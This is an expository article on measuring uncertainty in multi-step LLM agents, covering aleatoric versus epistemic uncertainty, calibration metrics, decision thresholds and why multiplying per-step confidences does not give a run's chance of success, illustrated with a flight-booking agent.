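# Uncertainty in AI agents that act in many steps, and whether it needs a new theory

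## How uncertainty is measured for a single answer, and what an agent adds

Uncertainty quantification estimates how likely a system's output is to be wrong. Machine-learning researchers built most of its methods for cases where a model takes an input and returns an output, and someone then checks whether the output was right. Language models now also work as *agents*, systems that carry out a task by choosing actions, calling tools such as search engines or booking systems, reading the results and acting again. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found almost no papers on the uncertainty of such agents before 2024 and a fast-growing number since. Much of this literature is about whether the older methods can be extended to agents or whether agents need their own theory.

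### An agent's run

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a flight-booking agent. Suppose that on Monday 8 June a user writes, "Book me a flight to Lisbon next Friday." Some people would mean the 12th, others the 19th. The agent looks up the user's profile in the airline's database and finds a name and a payment card. It searches for flights on the 12th and finds four. It books the cheapest, pays, and receives a confirmation.

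The whole sequence from request to confirmation is a *run* (many papers say "trajectory"), and each action together with the observation that follows it is a *step*. Lin and colleagues write a run as s₀, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on, where s₀ is the initial state (here the request), aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is the observation. The history hₜ is everything up to and including step t. Yₜ is 1 if step t did what it was supposed to do, and Y is 1 if the run achieved what the user wanted. A search that returns the correct flights for the 12th succeeds as a step, but the run fails if the user meant the 19th.

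### Noise and ignorance

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard setting for a single prediction. A learner receives pairs of inputs and outcomes, assumed to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. It picks a model that maps inputs to outcomes, then predicts the outcome for one new input. *Single-prediction theory* covers the methods for measuring uncertainty about that outcome.

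The best-known distinction is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Somebody who speaks no Swahili might say fifty-fifty both when asked whether a coin will land heads or tails and when asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail. Their uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would settle it, while their uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because nothing can settle it before the coin lands. The difference may not matter for a system that must answer at once, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede, but it starts to matter when the system can decline, wait or look something up.

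The split has an exact form, which Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derive in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. It uses entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when one outcome is certain and, for two outcomes, reaches one bit when they are equally likely. The calculation starts from many candidate settings θ of the model's parameters, each weighted by its probability given the training data. For an input x and an answer y,

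H(y | x) = average over θ of H(y | x, θ) + I(y; θ | x).

The left side is the total predictive entropy, the spread of the forecast after averaging all the candidates. The first term on the right is the average spread of the candidates' individual forecasts, and it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters. It measures how much the candidates' forecasts differ, which is the epistemic uncertainty.

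For the coin, every candidate forecasts fifty-fifty, so the total and average entropy are both one bit and the mutual information is zero. For the Swahili word, suppose half the candidates are certain of "head" and half are certain of "tail". The averaged forecast is still fifty-fifty and the total entropy is still one bit, but each candidate's own entropy is zero, so the mutual information is one bit, all of it from disagreement between the candidates. Mutual information also equals how much one can expect to learn about the parameters from finding out the true answer. Depeweg and colleagues used it to choose which data to collect next. In two of three toy problems, this gave clearly better predictions than choosing by total entropy, and in the third the two methods performed about equally well.

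Language models make the formula awkward to apply. A company deploys one trained model, so there is one θ and nothing for it to disagree with. The mutual information is then zero by construction, and, as Lin and colleagues point out, all the entropy lands in the aleatoric term even where the model simply lacks the fact. Researchers use stand-ins, for instance several differently fine-tuned copies of a model. (Where the line between the two kinds runs is itself in dispute.)

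### Scoring a confidence

A method that gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1 is *calibrated* if, among answers given confidence p, a fraction p are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the departure from calibration. It groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighting each bin by its size. The *Brier score* is the average of (c − Y)², where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. *AUROC* depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

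These measures can come apart badly. Take 100 questions, of which a model gets 60 right, and three ways of attaching confidences to its answers:

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for 50 answers (45 right), 0.3 for the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 and 0.8 for the same two groups | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to double-check. The Brier score accounts for this, and sorting the answers into a good half and a bad half lowers it by 0.09. Inflating the numbers afterwards raises the Brier score by 0.13 but leaves AUROC unchanged. ECE also depends on how the bins are drawn, sometimes enough to change which of two methods looks better.

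Real models can score much worse than any of the good rows. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from 2025 how confident they were in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 0.89, with an ECE of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.49. All ten models had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 always gets.

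### Getting a number out of a language model

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a probability for each. The most direct measure of its confidence is therefore the probability of the tokens in its answer, often corrected for length. This measure requires no extra computation, but many leading models do not expose the probabilities, and the probabilities reflect doubt about the phrasing as well as doubt about the facts. For example, a model divides probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" although they are the same answer.

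Agreement among repeated samples needs no such access. One asks the model the same question K times and measures the share of samples that give the most common answer. For free text, this requires deciding which answers count as the same. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) automates that decision by grouping answers that entail each other. It samples ten answers and computes the entropy over the groups. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, this *semantic entropy* predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over the word sequences. The grouping can be wrong. For example, it once treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so the method reported uncertainty where there was none.

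The models in that study are long out of date, but its main limitation would also apply to newer models. Semantic entropy only detects answers that vary from sample to sample, so a model that makes the same mistake in all ten samples has a semantic entropy of zero. If the flight agent's model reads "next Friday" as the 12th in every sample, it will look certain even if the user meant a different date.

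The remaining option, *stated confidence*, is to ask the model how sure it is. This takes little compute and works with any model, but no theory links the stated number to how often the model is right. Lin and colleagues report that the numbers tend to be high and round.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared two signals, stated confidence and agreement among samples, on three open models that reason at length before answering. On mathematics, a single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. Averaging stated confidence over eight samples raised that to 0.81, and agreement among eight samples reached 0.79. A plain average of the two signals from two samples reached 0.84, higher than either signal alone from eight. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026)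 also found that pooling samples beats a single stated confidence in most settings. The exception was a test where the models were nearly always right, and a few stray samples lowered the confidence below the true accuracy.

It is less clear whether token probabilities or stated confidence is the better measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier studies with conflicting results, and shows that which one appears better can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical. For agents, the choice also depends on how much computation each method needs. Resampling a sentence ten times is practical, but Oh and colleagues consider resampling long runs infeasible.

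### From a number to an act

A confidence is useful when somebody acts on it, and the standard rule for acting is to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. The acts are taking it or leaving it, the states of the world are rain or no rain, and the outcomes are being wet, being dry, or being dry but carrying an umbrella. The decision-maker gives each outcome a utility, weights it by the probability of the state that leads to it, sums the results for each act, and picks the act with the highest total.

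Wang and colleagues apply this to a single question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and declining earns 0. Answering with confidence c then has an expected utility of c − (1 − c)λ, which is at least zero exactly when c ≥ λ/(1 + λ). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing the same trade-off into exam instructions for models: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A threshold of 0.9 goes with a penalty of 9. For the flight agent, suppose a ticket for the wrong day does four times as much harm as the right ticket does good. The threshold is then 0.8, and an agent that puts 0.7 on the 12th should not book. (It could also ask the user, an option that decision theory prices through the value of information.)

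Models mostly fail to follow this rule. When Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, the share of questions the models declined hardly changed. Scores rose when the researchers applied the rule for the models, using each model's stated confidence. GPT-5-mini's score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 under penalties of 10 and above, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Even with this help, all ten models did worse on this exam than a model that declined every question, which would have scored zero. The models therefore don't act on their stated confidence, which is also too high to act on safely, but neither fault is evidence against the rule.

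### What a run adds

A test of a single answer involves a question, an answer and a mark. An agent's run involves more, starting with tools, which bring in information from outside the model. The airline's search, for example, may return a fare that expired an hour ago or a list with half the flights missing. Examining the model's parameters wouldn't reveal these errors, but repeating the query might.

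An agent's memory can keep a conclusion without recording how uncertain it was. If the agent guesses the date of a flight in its first step and notes "user flies on the 12th", it will later treat that guess as a fact. Several agents may also share the work, with one searching, another paying and a third checking. If they all run on the same underlying model, all three may agree on the 12th because they make the same mistake.

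Feedback also tends to come late. The user may not discover the wrong date until they reach the airport, and nobody has graded the steps in between. Researchers also have little feedback on individual steps. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only 4 score every turn. Finally, some actions cannot be undone. Searching for the wrong date wastes a few seconds, but buying a non-refundable ticket for that date costs the fare, so two steps with the same chance of error can need quite different handling.

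Entropy does extend to all this, at least in theory. Oh and colleagues write the uncertainty of a run as the uncertainty in the initial request plus, for each step, the uncertainty of the action given what came before and that of the observation given the action. Single-answer methods are the special case with one action and no tools. Most of them also drop the term for the request, which covers the uncertainty about the two Fridays. The terms are harder to estimate than to write down, because they depend on users and tools whose behaviour the agent's model was not built to predict.

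### Three things called "classical"

Whether any of this calls for a new theory depends on which old theory a writer means, and writers call several different theories "classical".

When papers on agents refer to the older theory of uncertainty, they often mean the theory of single predictions. Lin and colleagues use the term this way for the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and they list uncertainty from tools, from accumulation over steps, and from other agents as additions to it. An agent's run has many steps, so a theory built for one input and one output needs some addition. The disagreement is over how much of that theory still applies to agents.

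The same authors also call *sequential Bayesian decision theory* "classical", which has dealt with many steps from the start. Its ideal agent assigns probabilities to hidden facts, such as which Friday the user meant, updates them after each observation, and chooses actions that maximize expected utility over the whole sequence. The theory already covers much of what looks new compared with single-prediction theory. If it is the baseline, agents could well need better approximations but no new principles.

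Both of these theories assume a more basic one, probability over a fixed list of possibilities. Leonard Savage, the statistician who laid the standard foundations of Bayesian decision theory, restricted it to what he called small worlds. According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory anywhere else. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the restriction through two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world there are bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. An agent choosing between the 12th and the 19th is in a small world. If the user's passport has expired and the agent has never considered passports, updating its probabilities for the two dates will not reveal the problem. A new theory at this basic level would have to change how an agent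 represents possibilities, and adding more steps to the old theory would not do that.

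## Conceptual arguments about reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Single-prediction theory divides uncertainty into aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible), and part of the case for a new theory of agents is a criticism of that split. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that researchers define the two kinds in contradictory ways even for a single prediction, and that once an agent can talk to its user, which uncertainties are reducible depends on one's viewpoint. Fixing the definitions would not solve the problem with conversations, so the two criticisms need separate answers.

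### Maximal or minimal ignorance

Their simplest example is a learner that predicts a yes-or-no outcome for one input. Its only parameter, θ, is the probability of "yes". After training, only θ = 0 and θ = 1 still fit the data, and they are equally plausible. The outcome is therefore certain, but the data don't show whether it is "yes" or "no". How much epistemic uncertainty does the learner have?

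Measured by the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, the learner's epistemic uncertainty is one bit, the maximum possible and the same as for the Swahili word. Wimmer and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that Kirchhof and colleagues discuss, start from axioms under which epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the set of plausible models shrinks. This learner has eliminated every value of θ between 0 and 1, so by their axioms its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. It would be highest if every θ from 0 to 1 were equally plausible. Mutual information ranks the two cases the other way round. It is only about 0.28 bits for the even spread, because most values of θ leave the outcome uncertain. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how far an input lies from the training data, and the example doesn't contain enough information to apply that measure.

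The conflict is real, but it is mostly about terminology. Mutual information measures how much this learner would gain from seeing the outcome once, which would tell it everything it wants to know. The axioms measure how far it has narrowed down the models it started with, and it has also ruled out nearly all of them. A flight agent that has narrowed the date down to two Fridays is in the same position. Mutual information is more useful for deciding whether to ask the user, since one reply would settle the date.

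### Error from a model that is too simple

Researchers disagree about what "aleatoric" means. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some error will remain however much data they add, because the line cannot bend. Researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that remains with the best model in the chosen class will count this error as aleatoric. Others, including Hüllermeier and Waegeman, reserve the term for noise that no model could remove, and a curved model would remove this error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call doubt about the right class of models *model uncertainty* and classify it as epistemic. They concede that researchers usually just assume the class is right, because measuring this doubt would mean comparing whole classes of models, which the two do not think is feasible in practice.

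A practitioner who sees uncertainty labelled "irreducible" may stop looking for a better model. The choice of what to count as irreducible also changes the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, since many methods compute it by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total.

The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the inputs as well as the model class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two groups of data points that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. The second feature removes the noise, but the learner then needs more data to fit its model, so epistemic uncertainty goes up.

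A 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, on which Kirchhof and colleagues rely, found that the standard aleatoric and epistemic estimates are strongly correlated in practice. Across methods from ensembles of neural networks to Gaussian processes, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means that both put all inputs in the same order. Both estimates did about equally well at spotting inputs unlike the training data, which is supposed to be a task for epistemic estimates, and at predicting noise in human annotators' labels, which is supposed to be a task for aleatoric ones.

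In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) attribute such results to poor estimates. The standard formulas approximate quantities that one could know exactly only with infinite data. The researchers checked this on models simple enough to give the exact answer, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. Mutual information could be a poor estimate of how far the prediction's entropy would eventually fall, but the error disappeared as observations accumulated.

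This is a fair defence of the distinction, but it doesn't help much with a deployed language model, where only the estimates are available. There is also reason to expect estimates of reducible and irreducible uncertainty to be somewhat entangled whatever the estimator, because uncertainty about which model is right includes uncertainty about how noisy the world is.

### An agent that can ask

The argument specific to agents would hold even if uncertainty estimates were perfect. Kirchhof and colleagues write xₜ for the conversation up to time t and Y for the right answer, and they assume that the user's question stays the same throughout. If the user has written only "next Friday", the text does not determine the date. Given only xₜ, the uncertainty is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But the agent can ask which Friday the user means, so the uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic.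 Someone who calls it aleatoric can reply that asking only moves the agent to a different, less ambiguous input, xₜ₊₁, to which someone who calls it epistemic can reply that the agent was always able to reach that input.

This goes a little further than the example of the extra feature. Adding a column to a table changes the space of possible inputs, so it is unsurprising that the labels change too. But a chatbot's input space stays the same when the user replies, since its inputs are strings of text before and after the reply.

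The underlying idea comes from structural engineering. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) argues that whether an uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) depends on the modeller. It is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. By this definition, uncertainty in a conversation would be epistemic while the agent plans to ask more questions, aleatoric once it stops, and epistemic again if it thinks of another question. *Drift-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on faulty user inputs, similarly argues that uncertainty that looks irreducible at the start of a dialogue often disappears after a clarification.

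Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen nevertheless keep the labels. They think it useful to mark which uncertainties someone could reduce, and their other reason is that shared ignorance makes events depend on each other. This dependence matters a good deal for agents. If an agent books a flight and a hotel on the same guess about the date, both bookings are right or both are wrong. Anyone who models the doubt as separate noise in each booking will miss this. Engineers still use the split. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat the two kinds as different in meaning although they usually occur together. For example, wind is random, but engineers know its statistics only from limited records, so Li and colleagues consider the model of the randomness epistemically uncertain.

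Whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on the actions available to the agent, which largely explains the switching between labels. An agent that can only search the airline's site cannot reduce its doubt about the user's travel date. If it can also message the user, it can reduce that doubt by asking, unless the user hasn't decided yet. Single-prediction theory could usually leave out the available actions because it mainly dealt with one, collecting more training data.

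### What the user left unsaid

Kirchhof and colleagues want researchers to study *underspecification*, the uncertainty that arises because the user has not said fully what is wanted or has left out facts that matter. For the case where the task itself is unclear, they average over the possible tasks t:

P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | t) P(t | x) dt.

Here x is the conversation so far and y is the output. P(t | x) is the probability that the user has task t in mind, and P(y | t) is the probability of output y if that is the task. For the flight agent, the integral is a sum over two tasks. If the agent assigns probability 0.7 to the 12th and would certainly book the right day if it knew the task, it books the 12th with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

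This is the ordinary rule for averaging over something unknown, with tasks in place of the parameters in the earlier decomposition. The entropy splits in the same way. The output has 0.88 bits of entropy and the entropy within each task is zero, so all 0.88 bits are mutual information between the output and the task. Probability theory can therefore describe underspecification, at least for an agent that has thought of all the tasks the user might mean.

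It does not fit the usual definitions, though, because they treat "more training data would not remove it" and "no further information would remove it" as the same test. The doubt about the date passes only the first. Even a perfectly trained model would have that doubt, since the missing fact is in the user's head, but the user could remove it by supplying the date.

Facts can also be missing when the task is clear. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of asking when the first Harry Potter film came out, since the answer depends on the country. They cite Min and colleagues, who found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches. Someone using a table of data can see which columns have gaps, but there is no limit to the context that might matter to a request. The user may not know the missing fact either, and then asking them doesn't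 help.

A better framework should mainly separate uncertainties that call for different responses. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent report its confidence in the next action separately from its uncertainty about the request. A shopping agent may be unsure because forty shirts fit the description or because the user never gave a size, and only the missing size is a good reason to ask. Kirchhof and colleagues would have the agent use words as well as numbers, telling the user which possibilities remain, why it cannot choose between them and what would resolve the uncertainty.

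### Five sources, or two kinds in new places

Lin and colleagues keep the two classical kinds of uncertainty and add three sources that they consider specific to agents. The first three columns below follow their list, and the last restates each source in the classical terms.

| Source | Example | Response | In the older terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | An instruction with several valid readings | Ask the user | Reducible, if the user can answer |
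| Epistemic | A missing or outdated fact | Look it up or defer | Epistemic |
| Tools and environment | An unreliable service, contradictory search results | Verify or repeat the query | Either kind |
| Accumulation | An early misreading that later steps build on | Replan or roll back | Either kind, carried forward |
| Other agents | Agents that agree because they share an error | Weigh claims, keep dissent | Either kind, passed on without its origin |

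The aleatoric row shows that the labels are hard to apply consistently. Lin and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, but they include the ambiguous instruction in that row and recommend asking a clarifying question to reduce the uncertainty.

Tools do not seem to add a new kind of uncertainty. Suppose an airline's search returns an outdated fare one time in ten, at random. For a single query, this is noise. If the errors are independent, the chance that two queries both return outdated fares is one in a hundred, so repeating the query helps. If the agent has never used the service and doesn't know how often it fails, its uncertainty about the failure rate is epistemic. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction in an appendix. The list of unknowns must expand, however, to include facts about the airline's server as well as the model's parameters.

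They say just as directly that accumulation describes how either kind of uncertainty changes over a run and is not another kind. An agent that misreads the date in step one has an ordinary doubt about what the user meant. Later steps spread the consequences and make the source of the error harder to find. To handle this, a theory has to represent how the steps depend on each other, but that gives no reason to add a third kind of uncertainty.

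Uncertainty from other agents is the strongest candidate for something new, but probability theory can already represent it. An agent that accepts another agent's claim also takes on uncertainty that it cannot see, and agents built on the same model may agree only because they share a mistake. Similar problems arise when people pass on hearsay, and probability theory can represent both an unreliable witness and two witnesses with a common source. The receiving agent lacks a record of how sure the other agent was, and why.

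So the three additions are new places and routes for the two old kinds of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues largely accept this, and write that their agent-specific labels "can overlap the classical pair". They keep the longer list because it separates responses that the two-way scheme groups together, such as querying a service again and undoing several steps. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't show that agents have uncertainties the older concepts cannot describe. Some researchers still use only the two kinds. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) sorts the uncertainties of systems with many agents, such as software for heart ultrasound, into those that better knowledge could reduce and those that it could not. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) is closer to Lin and colleagues' view. It calls the two-way scheme "too crude" for language models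 but allows that the scheme may be an important conceptual foundation.

### Defining the split by expected loss

Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the two terms remain useful while a model is in training, particularly for choosing which data to label next, and that they convey the rough intention behind a method. They would also keep expressing confidence as plain numbers where another program has to act on it. They ask anyone who uses the terms to define them and state their purpose.

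Bickford Smith and colleagues supply such a definition, though they would rather retire the old terms than rescue them. They start from a decision. Let z be the unknown fact, a an action, and ℓ(a, z) the loss from taking action a when the truth is z. The uncertainty of a belief p is then the expected loss of the best action available under that belief:

h(p) = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)], with z drawn from p.

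If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If the action is to assign a probability to each outcome and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome, h is the entropy. The reducible uncertainty is the current h minus the expected h after gathering more data, so it depends on the policy for choosing which data to gather.

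In the flight example, suppose a wrong ticket does four times as much harm as the right one does good. Measured against the best outcome, the right ticket loses 0, no ticket loses 1 and the wrong ticket loses 5. An agent that gives the 12th a probability of 0.7 expects to lose 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 by booking that day. Not booking loses only 1, so that is the better choice and h = 1. If the agent's policy is to ask and the user names the date, h falls to 0, and all of the uncertainty was reducible. If its policy is to search the airline's site again, h stays at 1, and none of the uncertainty was reducible. The stakes also affect h. If the airline refunds tickets for a small fee, so that a wrong one loses only 1.1, h is 0.33 with the same probabilities.

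This answers most of the objection that the label is only a modeller's choice. The modeller still has to choose a loss, a learning method and a policy for gathering data, but can write all three down. This approach also explains why the old split could look absolute. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that the policy can stop affecting the long-run result if the model is correctly specified, updates exactly by Bayes' rule and sees data from across the whole input space. These conditions are strict even for a single prediction, and an agent in the middle of a booking falls far short of them.

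A similar defence keeps the existing terms aleatoric and epistemic. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the expected loss that would remain if the learner knew the true θ, and epistemic uncertainty as the loss that knowing θ would remove. For an agent, the modeller still has to choose what θ contains, and that choice determines how a given doubt is classified. If θ is the share of users who mean the nearer Friday, the remaining doubt about a particular user is aleatoric, but the same doubt is epistemic if θ includes what that user meant.

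Estimating the reducible part is harder than defining it, because the agent must predict data it has not yet seen. Bickford Smith and colleagues expect such predictions to get worse the further ahead they reach, and advise estimating how much a limited amount of new data would reduce uncertainty. Their results on choosing training data support this advice. Choosing by mutual information led to better models than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to be the better guide to how much uncertainty would disappear in the long run. They suggest that mutual information did well because it tracks how much the model will learn from the next observation. For the flight agent, the next observation is the user's reply, so it needs some idea of how this user would answer before it can tell how much a question would help.

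## Formal results on why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the whole run

Expected loss measures the uncertainty in one decision, but a run contains many decisions, and each depends on the ones before it. Neither of the two obvious ways to combine uncertainty across steps, adding their entropies or multiplying their confidences, gives the chance that the run succeeds.

### The entropy of a run

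Oh and colleagues model a run as a chain of actions, observations and environment states. In step i, the agent takes action Aᵢ, the environment moves to state Eᵢ, and a user or tool returns observation Oᵢ. The state includes the conversation log, which the agent can read in full, and the airline's database, which the agent sees only through its tools. Each action depends on the previous state and observation, and each observation depends on the action and the new state. The state changes by a fixed rule. For instance, a booking always removes one seat.

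The entropy of two quantities together equals the entropy of the first plus the average entropy that remains in the second once one knows the first. Using this rule at every link of the chain gives

H(run) = H(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [H(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + H(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)],

where E₀ is the task and O₀ is the user's first message. The later states add no terms because they follow from what came before.

Older methods are special cases. For a chatbot that answers one question, the sum reduces to H(O₀) + H(A₁ | O₀). In chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, there are many actions but no further observations from outside, so the sum is H(O₀) plus the entropy of each piece of reasoning given the earlier ones. Some methods use the largest of these entropies instead of their sum, and others use a weighted average. Entropy is never negative, so the sum is at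 least as large as the largest term, which is at least as large as any weighted average.

For an agent that uses tools, the observation terms matter even if we only care about its actions. Suppose an agent always books the cheapest of four flights, and each is equally likely to be the cheapest today. Once the agent has seen the prices, its choice is certain, so the action term is zero. But before the search, there are two bits of uncertainty about which flight it will book, all in the observation term. As Lin and colleagues point out, adding up only the action terms therefore doesn't give the entropy of the action sequence.

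### Entropy and the chance of failure

Oh and colleagues want a measure of a run's uncertainty that is lower, on average, for successful runs than for failed ones. Entropy doesn't guarantee this. If four flights on the right day suit the user equally well and the agent picks one at random, its choice has two bits of entropy and no risk. But an agent that always books the wrong day has zero entropy and always fails. High uncertainty at a step may mean that the agent doesn't know what to do or that several actions would be fine, an open problem that Oh and colleagues call *intrinsic solution multiplicity*.

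This is because entropy depends only on how probable the possible runs are, not on which of them achieve the goal, so relabeling every success as a failure would not change it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that a robot's control program can produce very different movements from the same observation in a run that succeeds, so the variance of the movements reveals little about whether the run will fail. Low entropy can mislead too. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), researchers had a model restart wrong solutions to mathematics problems from various points. Solutions restarted from low-entropy points tended to stay wrong, while those restarted from high-entropy points reached the right answer more often.

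Grouping equivalent actions before computing the entropy, as semantic entropy does for sentences, would count the four suitable flights as one action with zero entropy. But whether actions are equivalent depends on their consequences as well as their wording. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries can return the same result, while the same call to a service can return different results after the environment has changed. The agent that always books the wrong day would also still have zero entropy after grouping.

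A further problem is that asking the user a question can make a run safer without lowering its total entropy. Suppose the user means the 12th with probability 0.7 and the 19th with probability 0.3. One agent books the 12th without asking and succeeds 70% of the time. Another asks, gets a truthful reply and always succeeds. If the initial term includes uncertainty about which day the user means, both runs have a total entropy of 0.88 bits. If it covers only the text of the request, the first agent's run has zero entropy and the second's has 0.88 bits, because the reply could be either day.

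Oh and colleagues propose a modified total to deal with this. When an action seeks information and has a sound basis in the conversation, they replace that step's entropy with the negative of the information the observation gives about the initial request. If the request includes the intended day, the total for the agent that asks falls from 0.88 bits to zero, while the silent agent's stays at 0.88. This ranks the two agents correctly, but the total is no longer the entropy of the run. The method also needs a classifier to identify which actions qualify, so some of the judgement about what helps the task has to come from outside the entropy calculation.

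### Calibrated steps with the wrong product

It is more direct to work with chances of success. Lin and colleagues apply the usual test of calibration both to the confidence cₜ in each step and to the estimated chance that the run succeeds. They require the run estimate to pass separately at every checkpoint, because errors at different checkpoints can cancel when pooled. For example, suppose the true chance of success is 0.8 early in runs and 0.6 late in runs. An estimator that gives 0.7 at both points looks perfectly calibrated if one pools equal numbers of early and late checkpoints.

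The formal results connect steps with runs by assuming that no failed step can be repaired, so a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do: Y = Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Y_T. Even then, multiplying the step confidences can give the wrong chance of success, as an example with a fair coin shows.

Suppose a run has two steps and the agent always carries out both. Both succeed if a fair coin lands heads, and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated for each. The product of the two confidences is 1/4, but the run succeeds with probability 1/2. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, a confidence of 1/2 is still perfectly calibrated for each step and the product is still 1/4, but the run can never succeed. The step confidences are the same in both cases but the chance of success is different, so no formula that uses only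 those confidences can be right in both.

The flight agent could produce either pattern. Suppose it considers the two Fridays equally likely. If it books the flight and the hotel on the same guess, both bookings are right or both are wrong, as with the first pair of steps. If it loses track and books the flight for the 12th and the hotel for the 19th, exactly one booking is always wrong.

For two steps, correlation accounts for the whole difference. Let p₁ and p₂ be the steps' overall success rates and ρ the correlation between their outcomes. Then

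Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, each square root is 0.3. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855, compared with 0.81 from multiplying p₁ and p₂. Positive correlation raises the chance because failures more often fall in the same runs, so fewer runs contain a failure.

With three or more steps, the success probability of each step and the correlations between all pairs still don't determine the probability that the whole run succeeds. Suppose the first two steps each succeed with probability 1/2, independently of each other, and the third succeeds exactly when the first two have the same outcome. Every pair of steps is independent, so all the pairwise correlations are zero, but all three steps succeed with probability 1/4, rather than the 1/8 expected if all three were independent. If the third step instead succeeds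 exactly when the first two differ, every pair is still independent, but the probability that all three succeed is zero.

The range of possible success rates for a run widens quickly as the number of steps grows. If every step succeeds 99% of the time, the run's success rate is at most 99%, which it reaches when all the failures fall in the same 1% of runs. It is lowest when no two failures fall in the same run, because each failure then ruins a different run.

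| Steps, each 99% reliable | Product | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.99 |

Other ways of combining step confidences have the same problem. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores a run by taking the last, the lowest or the average of its step confidences. It justifies the lowest with the principle that a run is only as reliable as its most uncertain step. For success rates, the lowest is the upper limit in the table, so it is correct only when the weakest step also fails in every run where another step fails. The last and the average can exceed that limit. If the first of two steps has a success rate of 0.5 and the second 0.99, the run succeeds at most half the time, but the average is about 0.75 and the last is 0.99.

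### Multiplying conditional probabilities

There is a product that is always exact under the no-repair assumption. Let qₜ be the probability that step t succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. By the ordinary chain rule of probability, the run's chance of success is

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T.

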